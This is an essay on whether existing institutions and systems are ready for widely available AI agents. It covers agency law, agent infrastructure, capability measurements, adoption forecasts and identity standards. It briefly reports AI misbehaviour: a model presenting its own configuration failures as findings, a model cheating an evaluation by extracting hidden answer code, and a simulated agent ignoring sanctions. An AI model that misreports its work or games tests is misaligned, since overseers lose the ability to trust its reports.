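# Is the world ready for widely available AI agents? Identity, payments, law, markets and oversight

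## Why existing systems are said to be unready for AI agents

Trade and public administration run on shared systems such as websites and user accounts, card payments, contract law, stock exchanges, courts and regulators. People built these systems for people and for companies that act through people, and much in them works only because the user has one body, gets tired and can go to prison. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an AI system that uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling as a person does. Other AI systems now write software, do market research and draft legal claims for their users. A number of economists, lawyers and computer scientists argue that the shared systems are not ready for AI agents, and that highly capable AI may reach nearly everyone before the systems are ready. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the institutions of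 the market "were built by and for human agents".

### Agents, principals and general intelligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, with little human direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and ordinary software. A chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site. An agent can also work from a loose instruction, unlike ordinary software, which needs exact ones. A single AI model can run as many agents at once, and each running copy (an "instance") has its own user, history, memory and tools.

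An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs human representatives such as brokers. In delegation, the principal grants an agent limited authority, with a stated scope and end. Scope matters because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, conventional agency rules hold principals responsible only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" sets almost no limits on that authority.

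Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, though some definitions are stricter than others. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that can do any task people routinely do. The argument about readiness depends little on which definition is used, because an agent can file ten thousand complaints in an afternoon without being general. More general agents can reach a wider range of systems.

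"Widely available" is the vaguest of these terms. It is best read as meaning that an ordinary person or small firm can get the capability cheaply from several providers without asking permission. That requires more than existence in a laboratory, but not everyday use. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) treats access as a risk factor separate from capability. AI text generation already meets the standard, since several providers offer it for free. The most capable agents cost money, which for now keeps some users out.

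### The argument and its premises

Writers on the subject seldom set the whole argument out in order. Put together from their work, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many systems rely on traits of their human users: one body, limited speed, effort that costs something, a legal identity, fear of sanctions.
2. AI agents lack these traits, or have them only through a principal.
3. Agents will spread before anyone changes the systems.
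4. Failures at machine speed and scale are hard to reverse.
5. So preparation must come first.

The table lists the traits, with one addition: people mostly make their mistakes separately.

| Assumption about the user | Where systems rely on it | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| One body, one participant | Online votes, limits per customer, product reviews | One operator can run thousands of copies, each posing as a separate user |
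| Human speed | Fraud checks, market supervision, sign-off by a manager | Thousands of decisions can pass before a person has read one |
| Effort costs something | Courts, complaints offices, freedom-of-information requests | Long, fluent submissions cost almost nothing |
| A legal identity | Contracts, lawsuits, credit ratings | An agent is not a legal entity, so someone has to link it to one |
| Fear of sanctions | Fines, criminal law, reputation | A penalty bites only through the agent's goals or its principal |
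| Separate mistakes | Market prices, financial stability | Copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same moment |

Copying has the fewest human precedents, and it affects more than the number of participants in a market. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, observe that an ordinary service contract combines a lasting provider, a skill, a duty to perform, liability and a claim to payment. This suits people, whose skills are slow to reproduce, but with agents these elements can be separated. They simulated a small market in which sixteen providers and an exact copy of each one's planning skill served 64 route-planning tasks. Three sets of rules treated the copies as new, independent suppliers, as extra capacity licensed out by the original owners, or as successors that shared their sources' duties. The computers did identical work on every task in all three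 runs, but the market ended with 40 participants when copies counted as suppliers or successors and 24 when they counted as licensed capacity. The rules also changed who owned the skill, who owed the work and who collected the money. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't test which rules hold up when something goes wrong. It does show that some institution has to decide how many suppliers there are, because the technical facts don't settle it.

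There is field evidence that existing systems rely on claims taking effort to write. Schmitz and colleagues scanned public services in 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources blamed on AI. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87 per cent of these cases, the surge came from legally sophisticated text that had become easy to produce. Some German social courts, for example, attributed most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. The services under most strain had few limits on the length or number of submissions. They had never needed any because good claims were hard to write.

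That is about the best evidence for the first premise, but it has weaknesses. An official's attribution does not prove cause, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. In nearly all the cases, a person submitted the chatbot's text by hand, so the chatbot did less than an agent would. The effects so far have been moderate.

Even legal identity, which looks like the firmest trait in the table, is an invention. Hadfield and Koh trace it to states that needed to tax and trade among strangers. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE, and Athens let only registered citizens own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. Agents have no equivalent registry today, but governments have built identity systems before, once commerce had grown beyond people who knew each other.

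It is less clear whether AI agents fear sanctions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. Because most of the sanctions went to one agent, the result is thin evidence about agents in general. It does suggest that punishment deters an agent only to the extent that it obstructs the goals the agent was instructed to pursue.

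The second premise depends on whether courts can find an agent's owner, who can still be fined or sued. If they always can, then agents lack a legal identity and a fear of punishment only in the way delivery vans do, and the law already handles harm caused by vans. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that courts will find the owner reliably. Agents "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will", and harm may come from a chain of systems from several companies, some of which no longer exist when investigators arrive. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a related worry that a sanctioned operator could start again with new agents unless the new ones inherit the old ones' record.

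The third premise, that agents will spread faster than the systems change, is a forecast, and critics who expect slow adoption reject it. The fourth is true of only some failures. A bank can void a fraudulent payment and a platform can take down a post, as Chan and colleagues note, but nobody can undo a physical injury.

If all four premises hold, waiting has a downside, but not every preparation needs to start now. Chan and colleagues say that infrastructure for capabilities that are still far off can wait. Schmitz and colleagues offer a better reason for an early start. They think governments can probably stop most floods of AI-written requests, but the measures available in a hurry are fees, caps and in-person appointments, which deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Identity checks and redesigned services can avoid much of that harm, but a large redesign can take years.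 On this view, the risk of starting late is having to use a worse remedy, rather than collapse.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Society is not ready" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often made to serve for another.

The mildest version of the claim is that existing systems cause friction and lost benefits. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), written by two people at the company Fewsats, describes an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, who wants to sell a sales dashboard online. Sam registers a domain name, types in a code sent to a phone, enters card details, clicks through a cloud provider's menus and copies tracking codes from a tutorial. Even the services that a program could operate require a person to open the account first. For this version to be true, such steps must stop agents or slow them down, working around the steps must take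 more money or effort than removing them, and the people or companies the agents act for must gain from the removal. No one has to be harmed. This version is the easiest to support, and the problem it describes is the most likely to be fixed without intervention, because companies profit from letting customers' agents in. Google, for example, has enlisted large enterprises for Agent2Agent, its protocol for communication between agents.

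A stronger version of the claim predicts widespread fraud, disputes and unfairness. For that to happen, the systems concerned must depend on human traits for protection, so that the absence of those traits leaves a gap. Capable agents must also be cheap enough for fraudsters and opportunists as well as careful firms, and institutions must respond late or bluntly. The government cases partly meet the first condition. Unfairness can also arise without fraud. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, which favours people who can afford those assistants.

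The strongest version of the claim is that agents could cause systemic or catastrophic harm, and it depends on more conditions than weaker versions do. Agents must carry a large share of economic activity, their errors must line up instead of cancelling out, the resulting trouble must reach ordinary firms and households, and no safeguard must stop it in time. According to Hadfield and Koh, market prices would stay sound despite shopping agents' mistakes if each buyer were too small to move prices, and if the mistakes were independent of one another and averaged out to zero. Many copies of one model, all favouring the same marketplace, would break the second condition. The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, which erased about $1 trillion of share value in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. Most of the value came back the same afternoon, so although the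 episode is good evidence that machines can act too fast for supervisors, it is rather poor evidence that the damage lasts. The case that general-purpose agents could cause such harm still rests mostly on analogy.

Fixing the problems in the mild version can also worsen those in the strong version. Friction limits the harm agents can do by keeping them out, so removing every obstacle that Sam met, and doing nothing else, makes the larger harms more likely.

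### Why an accidental, permeable agent economy is the default

The most widely used terms for the large-scale version of the problem come from *Virtual Agent Economies*, a September 2025 paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and classify such economies on two scales.

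Agent economies differ in origin and permeability. Their origin ranges from intentional to emergent. People design an intentional economy for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, while an emergent one develops as people adopt agents. Permeability is how much events among agents can affect the human economy, and vice versa. A test market with play money and no outside connections would be intentional and nearly impermeable. Early proposals for AI sandboxes were intentional but permeable. An emergent economy could be fairly impermeable if agents and people found it awkward to pay each other. When an economy is both emergent and permeable, the word "sandbox" means little, because the agents are taking part in the ordinary economy.

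That corner is where Tomašev and colleagues expect things to end up. Value pushes in that direction: an agent market sealed off from real goods and real money would be of no use to anybody. So does the structure of the choice. Permeability results from what everyone does together, and no single firm or government sets it. A company that keeps its own agents away from live payments gives up the gains and leaves the overall exposure about where it was. Lowering permeability is therefore a collective action problem, in which each party does best by letting others hold back. And since agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise them as they act, so the guardrails have to be in place beforehand. (Insulated agent markets are the paper's own preferred remedy.)

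The expectation deserves some caution because the paper openly assumes it and does not measure how permeable today's agent dealings are. Permeability is also somewhat more governed than the framing suggests, since agents mostly reach real money through banks, card networks and large platforms, any of which can refuse them or cap their spending. Agreement among the writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on one another's work. Tomašev and colleagues cite Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino for the statement that economic infrastructure serves only human and corporate users. Hadfield and Koh cite Chan and colleagues on the missing identity systems, and Hadfield is also a senior author of that paper. The literature is small, and several of its central statements rest more on argument than on data.

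### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., December 2025) describes "patchwork AGI", general capability that arises from many specialised agents working together. Much planning for AGI instead assumes that one laboratory will build, test and then release a single very capable system.

One example is a group of agents preparing a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides it into tasks. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and Agent A assembles the results into a summary. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. If agents could find and hire each other through common protocols, and could combine in this way for enough kinds of task,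 the network as a whole might do most of what people can do.

The example shows how the mechanism works but is weaker evidence that it is needed, since one good agent with a search tool and a code interpreter can now write such a report by itself. The economic argument is stronger. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms have reason to buy cheaper specialists and software that routes each task to the right one, however much the most capable model improves.

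Tomašev and colleagues explicitly draw on Drexler (2019), who argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence could take the form of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), an expanding range of systems that each perform bounded tasks, such as translation or the development of further services. In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented that January, Drexler (2019) used "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in AGI. Drexler found this picture partly reassuring, because developers could test stable, single-purpose services before release and nobody would need to build a self-modifying agent to get the benefits. Tomašev and colleagues keep this architecture, but their scenario is much less reassuring because agents from different owners connect into a whole that nobody develops and no laboratory is in a position to test.

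A government that plans to act when a company announces AGI may therefore never get that signal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no single member could, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually heavy traffic. They again tie the timing to friction. While connecting an agent to other systems stays costly, the network stays sparse. If common standards cut that cost to almost nothing, they expect that "hyper-adoption" could follow, and the agent economy could become complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

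### What the missing infrastructure would do

If the problem lies in the systems around agents, training the agents better will not fix all of it. Chan and colleagues compare this to road safety, where driver training helps but so do traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They call the equivalent of traffic lights "agent infrastructure", meaning shared technical systems and rules outside the agents that serve three functions: identifying agents, shaping their interactions, and detecting and remedying harm.

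1. Attribution links actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes tying an agent to a legal identity, which need not be public, certifying facts about the agent such as the tools it can use, and giving each instance an ID that carries this information.
2. Interaction covers how agents deal with others. Examples are separate channels for agent traffic on a website, oversight layers that let a person step in, protocols for messages between agents, and commitment devices such as escrow, which holds a payment until both sides perform.
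3. Response deals with what goes wrong, through systems for reporting incidents and "rollbacks" that void or undo an agent's actions.

The measures on this list address most of the assumptions in the table. Attribution compensates for agents' lack of a body and legal identity, and it restores some fear of sanctions by identifying the principal. Oversight layers and separate channels address speed. No measure directly addresses copies that all make the same mistake, and Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out diffuse effects such as unemployment.

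The functions also differ in how many parties have to cooperate before they work. An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a message protocol needs both sides to use it, but a single firm can install an oversight layer or a rollback tool and benefit immediately. Rollbacks can create what Chan and colleagues call moral hazard, because users who know that someone else will reverse an agent's mistakes have less reason to watch it. One remedy they suggest is to offer rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or bear part of the cost.

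## Estimating how much time there is to prepare

Whether AI agents outrun the systems they use depends on several lengths of time that people often run together. Suppose an ability that matters for commerce, such as negotiating a supply contract unaided, first appears in some laboratory's model *a* months from now. It becomes cheap and widely available *b* months after that, and heavy use follows *u* months later. Meanwhile governments and companies take *s* months to start preparing and *p* months to finish. They are ready in time if

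*s* + *p* ≤ *a* + *b* + *u*.

Evidence about *a* comes from capability tests, about *b* from the progress of cheap and freely downloadable models, about *u* from adoption figures, and about *p* from the history of past reforms. The evidence about *a* is by far the best, which may be why people discuss it so much, but most of the disagreement is about *u*.

### What agents can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled contractors attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

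success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

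A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run a purchasing department. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The contractors also started each task without prior context, so agents should be compared with a new hire rather than someone who knows the firm. A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for anything involving money. If *k* is 1 (a value chosen for illustration), a horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success becomes about 7 hours at 80 per cent and 16 minutes at 99 per cent. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

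Software suits this kind of test because a computer can check the answer. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

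A second measure is closer to paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 per cent, according to the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is strong evidence that progress extends beyond software. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because a freelance project comes with a written brief, and whoever wrote the brief has already done some of the thinking. The score also cannot rise sixteenfold again, because its maximum is 100 per cent.

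In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Some of the errors were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. One small employer's tasks can't represent the whole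 economy, but these results show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ a good deal in usefulness.

None of the three measures tests buying, bargaining or handling a dispute. For those activities, *a* has to be inferred from neighbouring skills.

### How far agents have spread

How much people use agents is harder to measure than what agents can do, especially for payments. When an agent buys something with its user's saved card, the bank sees an ordinary online purchase unless someone has labelled the agent. The lack of attribution described earlier therefore also makes it hard to collect statistics on these purchases. Shops can count visits that arrive from chatbots, but those visits include people who follow a chatbot's link and then pay themselves.

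The consultancy McKinsey projected in October 2025 that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases worldwide by 2030. This forecast should not be counted with measured payments, and it comes from a firm that sells advice on how to prepare for the change. McKinsey's survey of companies the following month is closer to a measurement. In it, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent were experimenting. "Somewhere" may mean a single team, and the survey predates several generations of models.

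High prices slow the spread of the most capable agents, but not of cheaper ones that are good enough for simple tasks such as ordering printer paper. Fable 5.2, the best model, costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads and $40 per million it writes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks are already not worth that price.

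Quality limits the use of agents less evenly. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would still reject or send back work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements, so a person has to check everything and the saving is small. Once a model's output is acceptable most of the time, the model can take over the whole task. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its test for this reason, and now partly automates it. If other employers do the same, steady progress in ability could produce sudden jumps in use, one task at a time.

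### How fast rules and shared systems change

Past reforms give some idea of *p*. The examples below come from payments and share trading, two of the systems agents are likely to use most.

| Reform | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts for single US shares after the flash crash | Crash in May 2010 | Regulator's approval in June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Chip cards in US shops | Visa's announcement in August 2011 | Liability for fraud shifts to shops without chip readers in October 2015 | About 4 years |
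| The same change at US fuel pumps | August 2011 | April 2021, after postponements | Nearly 10 years |
| Stronger identity checks on online payments in the EU | Directive adopted in November 2015 | End of the grace period in December 2020 | About 5 years |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Proposal in June 2023 | Early 2028 at the soonest | At least 4½ years |

The last row adds a transition of roughly 21 months to the almost three years that EU lawmakers took to agree on the regulation's text, which they did in April 2026. The transition, which is the figure people usually quote, is less than half of the total. The section on payments covers what the regulation requires.

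How quickly past reforms took effect depended on what had to change. US regulators could bring in trading halts within weeks because they already had authority over the few exchanges that ran the necessary software. Chip cards took longer because they needed new equipment at every till, and fuel pumps were the most expensive to replace. Agent infrastructure involves both kinds of reform, since one platform can set spending caps alone but many parties must recognise agent IDs.

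### The doubling calculation

Counting doublings is a common way to dramatise the mismatch. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 5.8 times in the 21 months between the agreement of a payment law and the day firms have to obey it. That is roughly a 57-fold increase, which would take a horizon of 27 hours to about 1,500 hours, or some nine months of full-time work.

Simple extrapolation has done fairly well recently. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median estimate). By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours makes the prediction look about right. The comparison is rough because METR had changed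 its tasks in between and the March estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The factor of 57 is still sensitive to small errors in the doubling time, because they compound. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time held up well, moving by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But making the 3.6-month doubling time 10 per cent longer would reduce the factor to 40, and making it 10 per cent shorter would raise it to 89.

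The starting point is less certain than the trend. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evaluator's choices also affect the estimates. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

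A 57-fold increase in task length is not evidence that agents are 57 times as capable, let alone 57 times as disruptive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with length, so recent doublings are more comparable with one another than with older ones. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat.

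The steepest progress may be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores gives the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratio falls to 33.

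Naam's contrast is real, but it depends on requiring an 80 per cent success rate. OpenAI estimated in a November 2026 report that its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on messy work, about a tenth of METR's figure. The success rate was 23 per cent in March, so agents are also improving quickly at real work, from a lower base.

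Progress could also outpace the trend if AI speeds up AI research. Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. Such a shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

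The calculation also has a weakness that better measurement would not fix, which is that rules need not improve 57-fold to keep up with agents whose horizons grow 57-fold. A requirement that every payment be traceable to a liable person works the same way whether the agent can plan for a day or a year, so counting doublings is little help in assessing it. Counting is more useful for a rule that relies on an employee reading each order before it goes out, which may fail long before the first doubling is over.

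### The case that change will be slow

The fullest argument for a long *u* is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but products need testing in the settings where people will use them, and organisations have to rewrite job descriptions, contracts and safety procedures. Regulation and caution slow the process further in areas such as medicine, where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades.

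Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Early factory owners swapped a steam engine for an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having a tool from relying on it. They cite survey evidence that 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI by 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

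*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a related explanation for why the benefits arrive late. A new general-purpose technology requires spending on training, redesigned processes and new business models. National accounts include the labour and money that go into this effort but omit most of the assets it creates. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates at first, then rises when firms use those assets to produce things that statisticians do count. On this account, weak productivity figures in 2026 would be poor evidence that AI agents are useless, because firms may still be reorganising. That delay would give anyone preparing rules more time.

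Many forecasters also expect a long wait for the most general AI. In a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming that it happens this century. On the same assumption, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047.

These arguments are convincing for a hospital or a car maker, but weaker where one person can use an agent without anyone else's cooperation. The German claimants whose AI-written letters filled the social courts in 2025 did not need an organisation to change first, and neither does a fraudster or a shopper with a phone. In such cases, the organisation that has to deal with the agent's output must adapt, and slow institutional change puts it at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning may therefore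 imply a long *u* for agents used inside large firms and a short one for agents that members of the public use in dealing with those firms.

### The case that change could be sudden

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2030, give or take a year. Part of the gap between that date and the institute's 2050 comes from how each defines AGI. The institute's definition requires AI to beat top professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so a single profession where AI lagged could delay the date for years after AI had taken over most office tasks. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Hassabis has better access to unreleased systems, but he also has a stake in the answer.

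We can't tell from either date when payment rules or court procedures need to be ready, since agents well short of AGI can already strain them. Tomašev and colleagues think common standards could bring "hyper-adoption", which could shorten *u* directly. Electrification was slow partly because every factory had to rebuild. If shops, banks and suppliers all accept one protocol, each new agent can reach all of them on the day of its release, and an improved model can replace the old one using the same connection, without any rebuilding.

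This reply is convincing for routine digital transactions, because the phones, payment accounts and online shops are already in place, but less so wherever somebody must first trust the agent. A company can connect a purchasing agent in an afternoon and still take a year to decide how much it may spend. Easy connections remove the technical part of *u* but leave the part that consists of contracts, insurance and experience with failure. How long that part lasts will differ by trade, and a single well-publicised success or loss could shorten or lengthen it.

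### The adaptation buffer

The gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is *b* in the inequality above. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called it an "adaptation buffer" in an April 2025 essay on AI misuse. The first model with a new ability tends to be expensive and controlled by one company. Competitors then match it, prices fall, and eventually somebody releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After that, the developer can no longer monitor users, withdraw access or keep safeguards in place. Toner suggests that society, knowing what is coming, use the interval to strengthen its defences.

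There is little time to prepare. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, remain some months behind at the end of 2026. Their benchmark scores may overstate their abilities, since two models with equal scores performed very differently on Epoch's own tasks, so the lag in dependable real-world work is probably longer.

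Developers can also create a buffer by deciding who gets what. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Such restrictions give defenders a head start, but only until a less restricted model catches up. (Proposals to hold models back for longer come up near the end, with the question of what to build first.)

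To apply the inequality, take an ability that the best models have today, so that *a* is 0, and a buffer of 3 months. A reform that starts at once and takes 21 months is ready in time only if heavy use begins at least 18 months after the ability becomes available. If lawmakers also need the 34 months that the EU spent on its payment text, that lag must be at least 52 months. Either reform would be fast enough if adoption takes decades, but if standard connections make adoption sudden, it would be better to rely on measures like the trading halts of 2010, which took five weeks because the regulator already had the power to impose them.

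## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

Agent identifiers will take longer to introduce than the trading halts of 2010 did, because many parties must recognise them. A hotel that receives a booking from software wants to know whether the visitor is an agent, whose agent it is, and what it is allowed to do. Websites' current checks don't reliably establish these things.

A password shows only that the visitor knows it, so if a traveller gives theirs to an agent, the website treats the agent as the traveller. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sharing passwords as a common way to give agents access and warns that companies may struggle to tell the agent from the customer. A password also gives access to the whole account, so an agent asked to change one reservation can cancel all of them.

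A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks visitors to pick out traffic lights or bicycles, is meant to separate people from machines. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported a program that solved every image puzzle in their tests of a widely used Google version. Harder puzzles would also shut out some people, and even a perfect CAPTCHA would not show who owns an agent or what it was told to do.

Account checks go further, since a bank inspects identity documents before it opens an account, but they don't establish who or what is using the account today. Many other services know their users only by a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues add that no comparable login exists for two agents dealing with each other, or for a third party, such as an insurer, that has agreed to take responsibility for an agent.

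### From identifier to revocation

A fuller procedure has seven steps.

1. **Issue an identifier.** The provider gives each running instance its own identifier.
2. **Bind it to a principal.** Someone checks who the principal is and records the link. Chan and colleagues compare this to a number plate, which leads to a driver through a registry.
3. **State the scope.** The principal sets out what the agent may do, up to what amount, until when, and whether it may hire other agents.
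4. **Sign each request.** The agent attaches a code that only the holder of its secret key could have produced.
5. **Verify.** The receiving service checks the signature, the expiry date and the scope, and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission.
6. **Log.** Each side keeps the signed records. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for logs that separate what the human intended from what the agent did, according to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.
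7. **Revoke.** The principal or provider cancels the permission, and services stop accepting it.

Binding is the step that depends most on facts outside the computer. If the provider accepted a forged passport, the later checks would all succeed but identify the wrong person.

### Signatures and the records built on them

A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers, called keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and its operator publishes the public key. Software signs a message *m* by computing a code *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message. If a booking is changed from two nights to three after signing, the check fails. A successful check shows that the signer had the private key, but other records are needed to establish who the signer was and whether they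 were honest.

HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets the sender of a web request sign chosen parts of it, such as the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the contents (a short code computed from them). Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, adds a way to find the public key needed to check the signature. The agent's operator publishes the key at a fixed address on its website, and each request points there. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests this way. A site that checks the signature learns that the visitor is automated and which company runs it, but not which of the company's users sent it or what that user allowed it to do.

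OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a user give an agent permission to act without sharing a password. The user logs in at the service that holds the account and approves a request, and the service issues the agent a token that allows certain actions for a limited time. Anyone who holds an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key, so a thief needs both. Older tokens also tend to grant broad permissions, and NIST points to a newer format, Rich Authorization Requests, that can specify narrow ones.

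OAuth can also record a chain of agents. Under a 2020 standard for exchanging tokens, a token can name the user and each agent that has acted for them. The standard requires the receiving service to decide access based on the user and the latest agent, and to treat earlier agents as background information. A hired agent could therefore have wider powers than the agent that hired it, unless the token's issuer prevents this. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to help narrow the authority at each step.

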